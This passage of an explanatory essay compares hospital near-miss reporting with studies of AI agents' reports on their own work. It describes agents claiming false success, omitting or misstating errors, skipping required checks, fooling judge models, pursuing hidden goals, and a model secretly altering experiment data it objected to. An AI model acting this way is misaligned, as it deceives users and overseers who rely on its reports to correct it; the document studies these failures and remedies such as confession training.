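One reason is paperwork, which one nurse said staff would drown in. Another is that many staff thought an error no longer counted once somebody had corrected it. In one case, a patient received short-acting insulin instead of long-acting. The nurses called a doctor, the team checked the patient's blood sugar, and the patient was fine. Although the wrong drug had reached the patient, the doctor saw no need for a report because they had recognised the mistake early.

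Staff also tended to think about one patient at a time. A nurse who can't read the dose on a prescription phones the doctor and asks. That keeps her patient safe, and a report would do nothing more for him, but the next nurse may have to decipher the same handwriting. Only a few interviewees thought beyond the individual patient. One physician wanted staff to report whenever two patients with the same surname were in neighbouring beds, because somebody would eventually confuse them.

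Other problems were so common that staff had stopped seeing them as problems. Requests for X-rays and scans disappeared on their way to the radiology department "all the time", which delayed treatment. Staff adapted, for instance by delivering the requests by hand, but nobody recorded the lost ones. NASA's engineers had at least analysed each damaged seal before accepting it.

The interviews covered one department, and senior staff suggested many of the participants, so the interviews are better evidence of why people don't report errors than of how often errors go unreported.

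### What nurses did while researchers watched

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) instead spent 239 hours watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 166 were problems, such as missing medicines or broken equipment, and 28 were errors, meaning tasks that somebody did wrongly or unnecessarily.

For 93% of the problems, the nurse got what she needed to continue and took the matter no further. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit may have run short, and nobody responsible for linen learned that there was too little. Nurses drew attention to the cause only 7% of the time, even though the researchers counted simply mentioning it to a manager as doing so.

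The 93% mostly describes missing supplies, so it is not the share of recovered errors that go unreported. Nurses may report errors even less often. Tucker and Edmondson point out that errors carry more stigma than problems, and that people don't know about their own errors while they are making them. About a third of the observation took place in one small hospital's intensive care unit, but the pattern was similar at all nine hospitals. The researchers had chosen eight of them because they were known for excellent nursing.

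Most of the nurses Tucker and Edmondson interviewed found it satisfying to work around an obstacle, and 70% believed their manager expected them to cope alone. One said that if she raised a small problem, her manager would tell her to solve it herself. A nurse who quietly copes looks competent, so the researchers suggest that managers value the "noisy complainer" who fixes a problem and also tells somebody about it.

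The Ontario nurse was right that nobody could report everything. The researchers saw about 6.5 failures per eight-hour shift. If each report took five minutes, reporting them all would take about 32 minutes, nearly as long as the 33 minutes per shift that nurses already lost to coping with failures. But there was only about one error per shift, so reporting only errors would take about five minutes. An AI agent can write such a report in seconds, so most of the burden would fall on the people who have to read it.

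### Who reports a near miss?

*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaires from 2,200 operating-room nurses at a two-campus hospital in Nanchong, China. In the previous twelve months, 1,551 of them (70.5%) had seen at least one near miss, most often a wrong count of instruments, sponges or needles. Only 478 of those 1,551 (30.8%) had formally reported one.

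That is a share of nurses, not of near misses, and a nurse who saw ten and reported one counts as a reporter. The nurses gave their numbers in bands, such as 2 to 5, so the exact share of near misses they reported is unknown. It is at most 37%, which assumes that each nurse saw the fewest and reported the most that her answers allow. Taking the middle of each band gives about a fifth. The hospital may have heard of a larger share of events than these figures suggest, because several nurses in one operating room can see the same miscount and leave one of them to report it.

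The strongest predictor of reporting was how well nurses thought the reporting system worked. The score combined four statements: that the nurse knew how to report, that reporting was easy, that she received feedback, and that reports prevented harm. Nurses who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average nurse and one in the top sixth, had 2.19 times the odds of having reported, which would raise a 31% chance to about 49%. An equal increase in the score for barriers, such as fear of blame and lack of time, was associated with 0.67 times the odds, which would lower a 31% chance to about 23%.

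Nurses who felt freer to speak up were no more likely to report once the researchers adjusted for the other factors. But scores for speaking up overlapped heavily with scores for those factors, so willingness to speak up may still matter. Reporting may also lead to some of the factors that predict it, since a nurse has to file a report before she can get feedback on it. Li and colleagues found that knowing how to report and finding it easy each predicted reporting too, though both may come with practice.

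The answers to individual questions suggest that the hospital could start by reducing fear of blame and giving more feedback. Of the nurses, 63% said that fear of blame kept them from reporting, and only 23% agreed that they received feedback after a report.

At the Chinese hospital that Feng and colleagues studied, 4% of nurses said they always reported mistakes that someone had corrected before they affected the patient, and about half said they rarely or never did. Lee (2021) interviewed nine South Korean nurses for *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*. One had never heard what came of a reported near miss and now skipped reporting. Another feared that reporting would hurt her pay, her chances of promotion and her colleagues' opinion of her.

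A third nurse had forgotten to take a patient's blood pressure and written down a plausible number. When the pressure was far too high the next day, she said it had looked normal when she checked. She asked Lee whether this was a near miss. The made-up reading was worse than an unreported repair, because anyone who read the chart would have relied on a measurement that nobody had taken.

### When reports double and errors fall

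Suppose a ward's staff catch and fix 1,000 errors in a year and report 50 of them. The hospital then shortens the reporting form, and managers start telling people what happened to their reports. The next year, staff catch and fix 800 errors and report 100. Reports have doubled even though errors have fallen by a fifth, because the share that staff report has risen from 5% to 12.5%.

A manager who sees only the reports can't tell this apart from a year in which errors doubled to 2,000 and staff still reported 5%. When staff report so few errors, a small change in their willingness to report can affect the number of reports more than a large change in safety. Even if she knew that staff had caught 200 fewer errors, she would need to find out whether they had made fewer or missed more.

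*Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes a method for interpreting near-miss counts. A hospital would first divide its near misses by patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day), so that a month doesn't look more dangerous just because the hospital was busier. It would then plot the rate on a control chart, which shows how far the rate normally varies by chance around its baseline.

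As'ad's invented hospital reports 10 near misses in a quarter with 50,000 patient-days, or 0.2 per 1,000. If that is its usual rate, anything from 1 to 19 reports is within the conventional limits of three standard deviations, so a rise to 13 would be no reason for alarm, but 20 would suggest that something had changed.

On the invented ward, the rate doubles if reports double and the number of patient-days stays the same, so the chart can't show what caused the increase. As'ad therefore recommends comparing near misses with harm to patients, the total number of reports, and surveys of staff attitudes. If near misses rise while harm falls, he suggests that staff are probably catching and reporting more. If both fall, he suspects that staff have tired of reporting, and advises the hospital to check before concluding that care has improved.

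These comparisons work only if the hospital can measure harm without relying on voluntary reports. Otherwise, a ward where people stop reporting will seem to have less harm as well as fewer near misses. A 2025 report by a US government inspector found that hospitals captured less than half of the events that harmed patients, according to a post published by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity.

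As'ad would also weight near misses by how bad the outcome could have been, and track how many led to a repair within 90 days and how many of those repairs lasted until day 180. He calls the framework conceptual. He derived it from published research and policy documents and has not tested it in a hospital. He also notes that a prompt, lasting repair may still not reduce harm.

Errors caught by a routine check are easier to interpret, because the check takes place whether or not anybody suspects a mistake. *Building a learning culture and prevention of error* (Arnold, 2017) describes a reporting system at an Australian radiotherapy centre, where staff filed 688 reports in three years, 533 of them about near misses. Fixed quality checks had caught 348 of these near misses. Arnold would keep those 348 in the count, though some people would exclude them because the checks worked as intended.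 Each began with a mistake at an earlier step, and together they show how heavily the centre relied on each check.

He wants the earlier steps to improve until the checks find nothing. But a check may also find nothing because it has stopped working. The hospital would have to test it, for example by planting a known error in a practice treatment plan.

### Do the programmes reduce harm?

There is little evidence that near-miss programmes make patients safer. Feng and colleagues note that most health care studies of near misses cover how common they are, why staff don't report them, and individual improvement projects. Crane and colleagues, for instance, collected 632 near misses through an anonymous system in North American medical practices and launched 32 improvement projects. Launching projects is better than collecting reports and fixing nothing, but it doesn't show that fewer patients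 came to harm.

As'ad cites systematic reviews in which only a minority of reported incidents led to changes in how a hospital works. In *Improving patient safety by learning from near misses*, a thesis that draws on other safety-critical industries, Woodier claims only that near misses may help hospitals understand their systems and build barriers.

Some hospitals run "good catch" schemes, which thank or reward people who report an error they stopped. A reward might offset some of the fear of blame. But if reports rise after the first awards, the hospital has learned only that awards produce reports, not whether errors or injuries have changed. The name may also be a drawback, because it encourages staff to see a near miss as proof that they coped. In the hurricane experiments, people who saw near misses that way took fewer precautions. Calling the same event a "near disaster" might prompt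 more repairs but discourage people from admitting to it.

A convincing study would start the programme on some wards before others. Reviewers who didn't know which wards had started would then search a random sample of patient records for harm. The study would also have to be large, because a hospital that averages ten serious drug injuries a year will often have seven or thirteen by chance. That variation could hide a 30% improvement or be mistaken for one.

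### Reports without investigations

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that hospitals had copied aviation's collection of reports but neglected the investigations that make reports useful. Early supporters of hospital reporting hoped it would work as it does in aviation, where finding a faulty orange wire in one aircraft leads airlines to check every aircraft of that type. Airlines can do this because they have people whose job is to investigate the wire and get it replaced.

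Hospitals mostly just archived their error reports. Macrae recalls that British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets of past investigations in 1989, most of them of only historical interest. A company that stores all its agents' trajectories but never reads them has a similar archive.

Macrae argues that in incident reporting "we collect too much and do too little". A national database for England and Wales held 1.7 million incidents, about a fifth of which were falls. He would count ordinary falls some other way and reserve reports for serious or surprising events. He would keep reports short, since first accounts are often wrong and investigators can gather the details later. He would also send them to an independent safety team, because a line manager might filter out bad news or punish the reporter.

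Macrae worries less than As'ad about the ambiguity of rising counts, because he doesn't want hospitals to measure safety by counting reports. When an airline draws attention to a hazard, its staff notice and report that hazard more often. This distorts the statistics but gives investigators more examples to work from.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues note in *The problem with root cause analysis* that health systems around the world also took root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Root cause analysis covers a range of methods for working out why a serious incident happened. Hospitals mainly use these methods after a patient has come to harm, so an error that a nurse has fixed will rarely qualify.

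England also created a national body, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch. Macrae (2018) called its creation "a watershed moment", though he had advised a parliamentary inquiry into how the health service investigates incidents and so was not a neutral observer. The branch investigates serious incidents, which leaves most recovered errors to the hospitals where they happen.

Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens defended the large collections of reports in *Opportunities for incident reporting* (2015). They had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. They agreed with Macrae that simply getting more reports was the wrong aim, but saw an opportunity to target particular disciplines or professions. In his *Author response* (2015), Macrae accepted that such analysis could produce valuable insights, but maintained that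 in many places collecting data was still distracting people from making improvements.

Experts also disagree about whether large collections can reveal rare dangers. A Danish group concluded that rare events are hard to find among reports because the search tools are poor, and that hospitals would do better to solve the problems they already know about. *Incident reporting* (2016), a letter from researchers who had run their own survey of experts, disagreed and suggested solving such problems nationally. A fault that each hospital sees once in ten years will look like bad luck locally, but a national database might contain a dozen examples. The Danish objection has probably weakened because language models can now search huge numbers of written reports, though somebody would still have to investigate the fault and get it repaired.

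## What do AI agents' reports leave out, and why?

An AI agent can write up a mistake in seconds, but its final reports still leave out a great deal. Researchers have compared these reports with the full record of the work, and have counted runs in which a good result or a confident message hid a problem. Three of these counts, of latent failures, corrupt successes and false successes, have similar names but measure different things. None of the three includes errors that the agent noticed and fixed.

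### Skipped checks

Rabinovich and colleagues built a program to find latent failures like the airline agent's unchecked cancellation. It uses a language model to turn each rule in the company's written policy into a short piece of code, called a guard, that tests whether the rule allows a given action. The guard for cancellations, for example, looks up the booking and checks its date.

After a run ends, the program finds every tool call that changed data and runs the guard for that call with the same details. When the guard reaches a look-up, the program searches the agent's earlier tool calls for the same look-up or one that would have supplied the same fact, such as a list of all the customer's bookings. If it finds neither, and the database still ended in the correct state, the run counts as a latent failure.

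The researchers tested six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each, with another model playing the customer. Latent failures made up 8.4% to 17.3% of the runs in which the agent changed any data. GPT-5 chat had the highest rate and Qwen2.5-72b had the lowest, but the researchers advise caution about Qwen's figure because the model changed data in 144 of its 200 runs, sometimes against policy. Only about 78 of its runs ended correctly, and about 12 of those (15%) were latent failures.

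The rate also depends on the search code. One of the researchers read about 400 runs by two of the agents and found latent failures in 7% of each agent's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex missed look-ups that the agents had made, and gave rates of 17% and 20%.

The agents' most common failure was moving a customer onto a flight without checking its status. The researchers had added the status tool to the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), so their design may have affected the rate. They used only one benchmark and did not cover rules about what an agent may tell customers. They found no clear link between how often a model openly broke policy and how often it skipped checks without a bad result. Six models are too few to rule out a link, but a company shouldn't assume that few visible violations mean few latent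 failures.

### Successes that broke the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses a broader category, corrupt success, for successful runs that fail any of six checks. It tested GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on customer service for an airline and an online shop. GPT-5 also acted as the judge, reading each run to check whether the agent had followed policy, described the policy correctly, done what it claimed to do, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

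Depending on the model and the type of work, between 27% and 78% of successful runs were corrupt, meaning they involved violations. Excluding these runs changed the ranking of the models. On the shop tasks, Mistral succeeded in 68% of its runs and Kimi in 61%, but only 16% of Mistral's runs were both successful and free of violations, compared with 27% of Kimi's.

The researchers then read all the airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 30 of GPT-5's 32, 34 of Kimi's 36 and 60 of Mistral's 63. The judge's flags were mostly right, but because the researchers read only flagged successes, they couldn't tell how many corrupt successes the judge had missed. The category also treats all violations alike, so a wrong statement about free baggage counts as much as a forbidden refund. A skipped check can count too, so some latent failures are also corrupt successes.

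In one of GPT-5's cases, the agent's report contradicted what it had found earlier in the run. A customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and asked for compensation. The agent looked up her account, which gave her membership as "regular", but later passed her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The colleague would have had no reason to doubt the summary. The run scored as a success because the agent had looked up the account and changed nothing in the database.

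A case from Kimi comes closer to a recovered error. A customer changed to a cheaper flight and asked for the refund on a certificate. When the airline's system rejected the certificate, the agent switched the refund to his gift card without asking him. The agent still got full marks on the benchmark because the gift card happened to be the expected answer.

### Failures reported as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied failed runs, mainly 1,730 failures among 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent's closing message claimed success. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to somebody else. The other 361 messages were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and a human check of 200 messages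 agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

Agents presented some of their failures as successes, and the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It also varied by type of work, from almost half in airline and shop tasks to 3% in telecoms tasks. The simulated telecoms customer could check the result independently, which may explain the low share, but Advani cautions that one type of work with 15 cases can't prove this.

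On a second benchmark, the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The models were older, and Advani included only agent designs that sometimes admitted failure.

Companies often use a second model as a judge to catch this kind of problem. Advani tested five models as judges and measured how often each rated a false success as more suspicious than a true one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge got above 65%. Rewording the judges' instructions or giving them a full specification of the task didn't help much.

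Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with a claim of success about 0.3 closer to "completed" than runs that ended with an admission, whatever had happened. Training on such ratings would favour agents that claim success. Hiding the closing message from the best judge raised its score from 58% to 64%, which supports this explanation, but the judge still did badly, so wording can't be the whole problem. On the second benchmark, where judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, they did little better than chance. Advani thinks they took a long list of actions as a sign of success.

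### How the three counts compare

Each study reports its rate out of a different total. The last column converts the rates to shares of all runs:

| | Result of the run | What went wrong | Rate in the study | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent failure | Correct | The agent skipped a required look-up | 8.4–17.3% of runs that changed data | 4–8.5% |
| Corrupt success | Scored as correct | The agent failed at least one of six checks on procedure | 27–78% of successes | 16–52% |
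| False success | Wrong | The agent claimed success | 36% of failures | 6% |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the last column doesn't show which problem is most common in practice.

The invented migration could fall into any of these groups. If the company required agents to check the connection setting before deleting anything, and the final database was correct, the first method would class the run as a latent failure. If the company banned deletions from the live table, the run would be a corrupt success. If the morning's records were gone for good, it would be a false success. The agent's noticing and restoring the empty table would not affect any of the three counts.

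### Errors that agents fix

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (52%). Two models drafted labels for the errors, and three researchers checked every one.

In 553 of the recoveries, the record shows that the agent recognised the error, because the agent said so or made a targeted correction. In the other 172, the error disappeared as the agent carried on working. In one example from the study, an agent keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then picks the right product. If the record shows every error the agents recognised, even completely candid agents could have reported only about three quarters of the recoveries.

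Many of the recoveries would not be worth reporting anyway. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, realised its mistake and reopened the airline's site. Nothing that anyone relied on was at risk. Duan and colleagues counted such slips along with more dangerous errors because they wanted to know when a person should step in.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors developed in 1,794 runs by coding agents built on 2025 models. In the 1,184 runs that failed, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. Errors that produce an early warning are presumably easier to fix. If so, a list of recovered errors will contain mostly errors that were easy to see, even if the agent reports honestly.

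Neither study compared the recoveries with what the agents told their users. The best available evidence on this comes from more general comparisons of agents' reports with their logs.

### Final reports compared with the logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They treated the agent's last message as its report and matched the report's claims to the actions in the log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

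The omissions are less serious than that figure suggests. The median session had 59 actions, and few developers would want to read about all of them. The log also covers the whole session, while the last message may cover only the developer's latest request. Agents sent about seven messages per session on average, and the earlier ones may report some of the missing actions.

More worryingly, reports were no fuller when the work had gone badly. They left out slightly more (1.6 percentage points) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent will report more when its work goes badly.

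Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the log supported, but the model they used for this accepted too many. It marked 67% of a sample of claims as supported, while a person who read the same logs marked 36%. They published the failed check and drew no conclusions from that measure. The same model had helped match claims to actions, but they argue that accepting too many matches would only make reports look more complete.

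Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how much a reader could learn from an agent's reports. Agents worked on 37 programming problems in four stages: they investigated, made a fix, tested it and reported the result, and assessed the remaining risk. A model then extracted facts from the full record and turned them into 4,799 questions, which other copies of the model answered from different material:

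| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| A reader with only the instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| A reader with everything the terminal had displayed | 73.6% |
| A reader with the full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself | 93.6% |

The gap remained even when the work succeeded. At the end of the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, readers of the reports still scored 35 percentage points below readers of the full record, even though the agents' last instruction was to assess the remaining risk. In one run, the agent had discovered that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other device when it should have logged the user out, but its reports didn't explain this.

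Two people examined a sample of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that 34% to 42% of the gap came from facts the reports never mentioned, and 55% to 59% from facts the reports mentioned without enough detail. For example, if the migrating agent had written "resolved an issue with the live table", it would have mentioned the deletion but not told the manager that the table had been empty or that the connection setting was still wrong.

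These results have limits. A model wrote the questions and may have favoured small details, such as the names of test files, that a supervisor doesn't need. But on questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor, the gap was still 36 points. The tasks were also easier than average, and the readers were models rather than people.

Omissions can also make a report false. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version. Because they counted false or unsupported claims,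 they would not have counted a report that left out a repair if all the claims it did make were true and supported.

It also suggests that judge models can do better than Advani found. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than Advani's judges. It caught 60% of unfaithful claims when they just asked it to find them, and 87% when they gave it a list of common kinds of false claim and had it check each claim against the record. The two studies set different tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

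### Why reports leave errors out

None of these studies set out to explain why agents omit recovered errors, but they support some explanations better than others.

The most likely reason is that agents write a final report to say whether the task is done. The manager asked for a migration, and "Migration complete, all checks passed" tells her that she has one. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model added a summary to the existing reports, and a reader then answered questions whose answers could not be inferred. An ordinary summary raised the share of correct answers only from 1.7% to 3.1%. When the instructions named the kinds of fact that reports usually lacked, the share rose to 60%, but those summaries were more than three times as long. At about the same length as the ordinary summaries, the share was only 11%. So the wording of the request mattered, but the extra length probably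 mattered more.

Reports also tend to follow the agent's plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared plans, logs and reports in 2,327 sessions. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work (correlation 0.55). The migrating agent would have planned to reformat the copy, load the new database and compare the results. It would not have planned to delete the live table and restore it, so a report that followed the plan would leave both out. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

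A repaired error may also look irrelevant to the result. By the end of the migration, the live table was full again and the comparison had passed, so there was no sign of the deletion. The doctor in the Ontario hospital reasoned similarly when he saw no need to report an insulin mix-up that the team had caught early. Agents may have picked up the same habit from human writing, though that is conjecture. But many of the facts omitted in Xu and colleagues' study were relevant to a supervisor.

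Agents may also leave out repairs because companies or users tell them to keep reports short, and a repair is easy to cut. None of the studies tested such instructions, but Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at about the same length. Readers' scores rose from 67% to 75%, so a shortage of space explains only part of the gap. The migrating agent could have written "Migration complete after I restored the live table from backup", which is five words longer than its actual report.

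On long tasks, the agent may no longer have the information. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it may replace the older part of the history with a summary. If the deletion and the restore came before that point, and the summary included only "live table verified", the agent could not mention them in its final report. This is also conjecture, and it can't be the main explanation for the gap that Xu and colleagues found, because their agents still answered 93.6% of the questions when asked directly. By the fourth stage, though, their reports failed to convey an average of about 22 facts, 19 of them from earlier stages.

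Finally, some errors never reach the agent. In a hypothetical case, a database tool loses its connection, retries automatically and returns only the word "success". If the first attempt had gone through, the retry might load the same customers twice, and the agent would see nothing unusual. Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent filtered out the evidence itself. It ran a program that checks code for errors, but displayed only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". It therefore saw only that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.

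A company could question the agent after a run to find out which of these explanations applies. Suppose an engineer asks, "Did any command change the live table?" If the agent describes the deletion, it had the information but left it out of the report, so a different request might have produced a better one. If the agent can't describe the deletion but the trajectory contains the delete command, the information was probably lost when the software shortened the history. If a change happened but the trajectory doesn't show it, the engineer needs the database's logs.

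Questioning the agent works for an engineer who already suspects a problem with the live table. The agents in Xu and colleagues' study did so well partly because the questions came from a model that had read the full record. A manager who has read only "Migration complete, all checks passed" has no reason to ask about the live table.

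## Can an AI agent be trained to report its own errors?

Developers can train an agent to admit its errors, but how well this works depends on how they reward admissions and whether the agent noticed the error. Most experiments have used models that took forbidden shortcuts or hid a goal, rather than agents that fixed an honest mistake.

### When silence pays

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a grader gives the migrating agent 1 point for a correct database but deducts 0.3 if it detects that the agent emptied the live table. The grader always detects the deletion if the final report mentions it, and one time in ten if the report doesn't. An agent that reports the deletion then scores 0.7, while one that omits it scores 0.97 on average. An extra penalty for concealment could make reporting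 score higher, but because the grader catches only a tenth of concealed deletions, that penalty would have to be more than 2.7 points, nine times the penalty for the deletion itself.

Training can discourage models from admitting errors even if nobody penalises admissions. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded only correct solutions. The models had already learned to admit when they failed. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and makes every word in the below-average ones less likely. Admissions appear in failed attempts, so the method discourages them too. This effect worked against admissions in all 517 relevant groups of attempts.

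Even so, training did not consistently make admissions rarer. The starting model admitted 68% of its failures. After training, 20 separately trained copies admitted 63% on average, and half of them had a higher rate than the starting model. The copies' rates ranged from 26% to 90%, although they were about equally good at the puzzle. In another experiment, the rate varied from 19% to 85% when the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding. Trying to shield admissions from the blame seemed to help in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but did not help reliably in larger experiments.

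When the reward doesn't depend on admissions, then, chance largely determines how often a model makes them, at least for these models and puzzles. Smaller tests on two other model families did not show as large a spread. A company that retrains its agent should still check whether the new version is as candid as the old one.

One remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In the small model, this penalty halved the spread between copies but reduced the share of puzzles solved by 6 percentage points. In a larger model, it raised the average rate of admissions from 32% to 80%, and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

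### How much should an admission earn?

A developer could also reward admissions of error directly. Feng and colleagues found that this can restore admissions if the model still makes some. In their programming experiments, a reward alone could not bring them back once the model had stopped making them, because there were none to reward.

The size of the reward matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, showed models a Python function and asked whether it was correct. The answer "correct" earned *b* points without any check. The answer "buggy" earned *r* points, but only if the model also gave an input that made the function fail. If such inputs work with probability *p*, then on a faulty function the honest answer earns *pr* on average and the bluff earns *b*. Honesty should therefore survive when

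*pr*/*b* > 1

For one of the models, *p* was 0.735 before this training, so the reward for a proven "buggy" had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". On the programming tasks and a set of logic puzzles, no model trained above this threshold ended up bluffing most of the time, but models trained below it often did unless practice raised *p* quickly enough.

When the reward for the honest answer was too large, with *pr* at three times *b*, the two programming models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct. Rewarding an agent too much for admitting errors might similarly lead it to report many that never happened.

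The comparison with agents' reports is loose, because these models were judging functions they had not written. But an agent's claim of "no errors to report" is hard to check, like a verdict of "correct", while a grader can check "I emptied the live table" by looking for the command in the trajectory.

### OpenAI's confessions

Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed a way to reward admissions without reducing the reward for the task. The method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* has four steps:

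1. The model does the task and gives its main answer, which a grader scores as usual.
2. A further request asks the model for a confession, a separate account of how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short.
3. A grader scores the confession only for honesty.
4. Training applies that score to the confession. Nothing the model admits there lowers the score of the main answer.

With this method, the migrating agent could confess to the deletion and still keep its full point for the database. It would also earn a separate reward for confessing honestly.

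OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks that could lead it to invent facts, break instructions, pursue a hidden aim or exploit a flaw in the grading. When the main answer hid a shortcoming, the confession often admitted it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) says the method seldom misses misbehaviour. But training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests much of the benefit came from asking for a separate account.

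The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the honesty grader. The OpenAI researchers found some support for this, especially when the misbehaviour was blatant. The assumption is weaker for errors that a grader can easily miss. If the grader accepts 90% of true admissions but also 95% of false denials, because it rarely detects the error, the agent earns more reward by denying the error, even though admitting it would not lower its score on the task.

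Models also admit to things they haven't done. In tests reported in *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct claimed four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model with no implanted fault that gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession. An engineer should therefore check a confession against the trajectory before acting on it.

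### Is this like immunity for pilots?

Confessions and the American pilots' scheme both separate the report from the penalty. A company could still act on other evidence, as the FAA does with radar data. It could penalise every deletion that a trace checker finds, whether or not the agent confessed, and never use the confession to set the task score. The agent would then lose nothing by confessing, and the company could still train it to make fewer errors.

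The two schemes cover different conduct, since the pilots' waiver is only for inadvertent violations, while OpenAI's tests included deliberate misconduct.

A pilot has a career to protect and remembers what happened to colleagues who reported errors. A promise of immunity can change what he expects to happen if he reports his own. An AI agent has no career and usually no memory of what followed its last report. Its tendency to report errors comes mainly from training.

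So a company doesn't have to spend years earning an agent's trust, but it can make its models less candid without breaking any promise. Suppose engineers want clean examples for training the next model, so they keep successful runs and discard any in which the agent reported an error. The agent wasn't penalised for those reports, but the next model may learn to report its errors less often.

An agent may also behave differently depending on what it believes the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run, and varied whether each believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The late version broke promises in 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.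 The early version's behaviour depended much less on these beliefs. An agent like the late version might reliably report its errors in training but stop when it concludes that nobody is grading its honesty.

### Practice at admitting mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 with examples instead of rewards. They used 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In every example, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The model therefore learned to make occasional mistakes and to admit them.

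The researchers then gave the model tasks with a secret second goal. In one, it had to plan a day trip and also send the user's location to an outside email address, a goal its instructions told it to keep confidential. When the researchers asked about hidden goals afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

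Surprisingly, practice on school questions carried over to secret goals. But the model was reporting its instructions, whether or not it had followed them, while an agent that reports a repair has to describe what it did. The secret goals were also part of the model's instructions, so the results may not apply to goals a model acquires in training.

The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the secret goal. As a side effect, when a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%.

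The method worked only if the model practised on its own mistakes. When it was trained only to admit false answers that the researchers had supplied, it revealed no details of the secret goals. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. On hard questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to give the factually correct verdict on its answers mostly removed the benefit. So if developers train an agent to confess to every error a trace checker finds, including errors the agent never noticed, it may learn to guess what the checker would say instead of reporting what it knows.

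This kind of training also depends on somebody asking. The researchers got more denials and refusals when they began with open questions than with multiple-choice ones. Anthropic reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, while working on an AI experiment it objected to, secretly replaced some of the data with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly. Several other models also made unauthorised changes but disclosed them.

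### A second persona that reviews the work

Confessions and Li and colleagues' method both train the same weights that do the task. Dietz and colleagues separate reporting from the task more completely. They add a small set of extra weights to a model and leave them switched off while it does the task. They then switch the weights on, and the model reviews its own answer as an "honest persona". Training the persona can't affect the work, because its weights are off while the model does the task.

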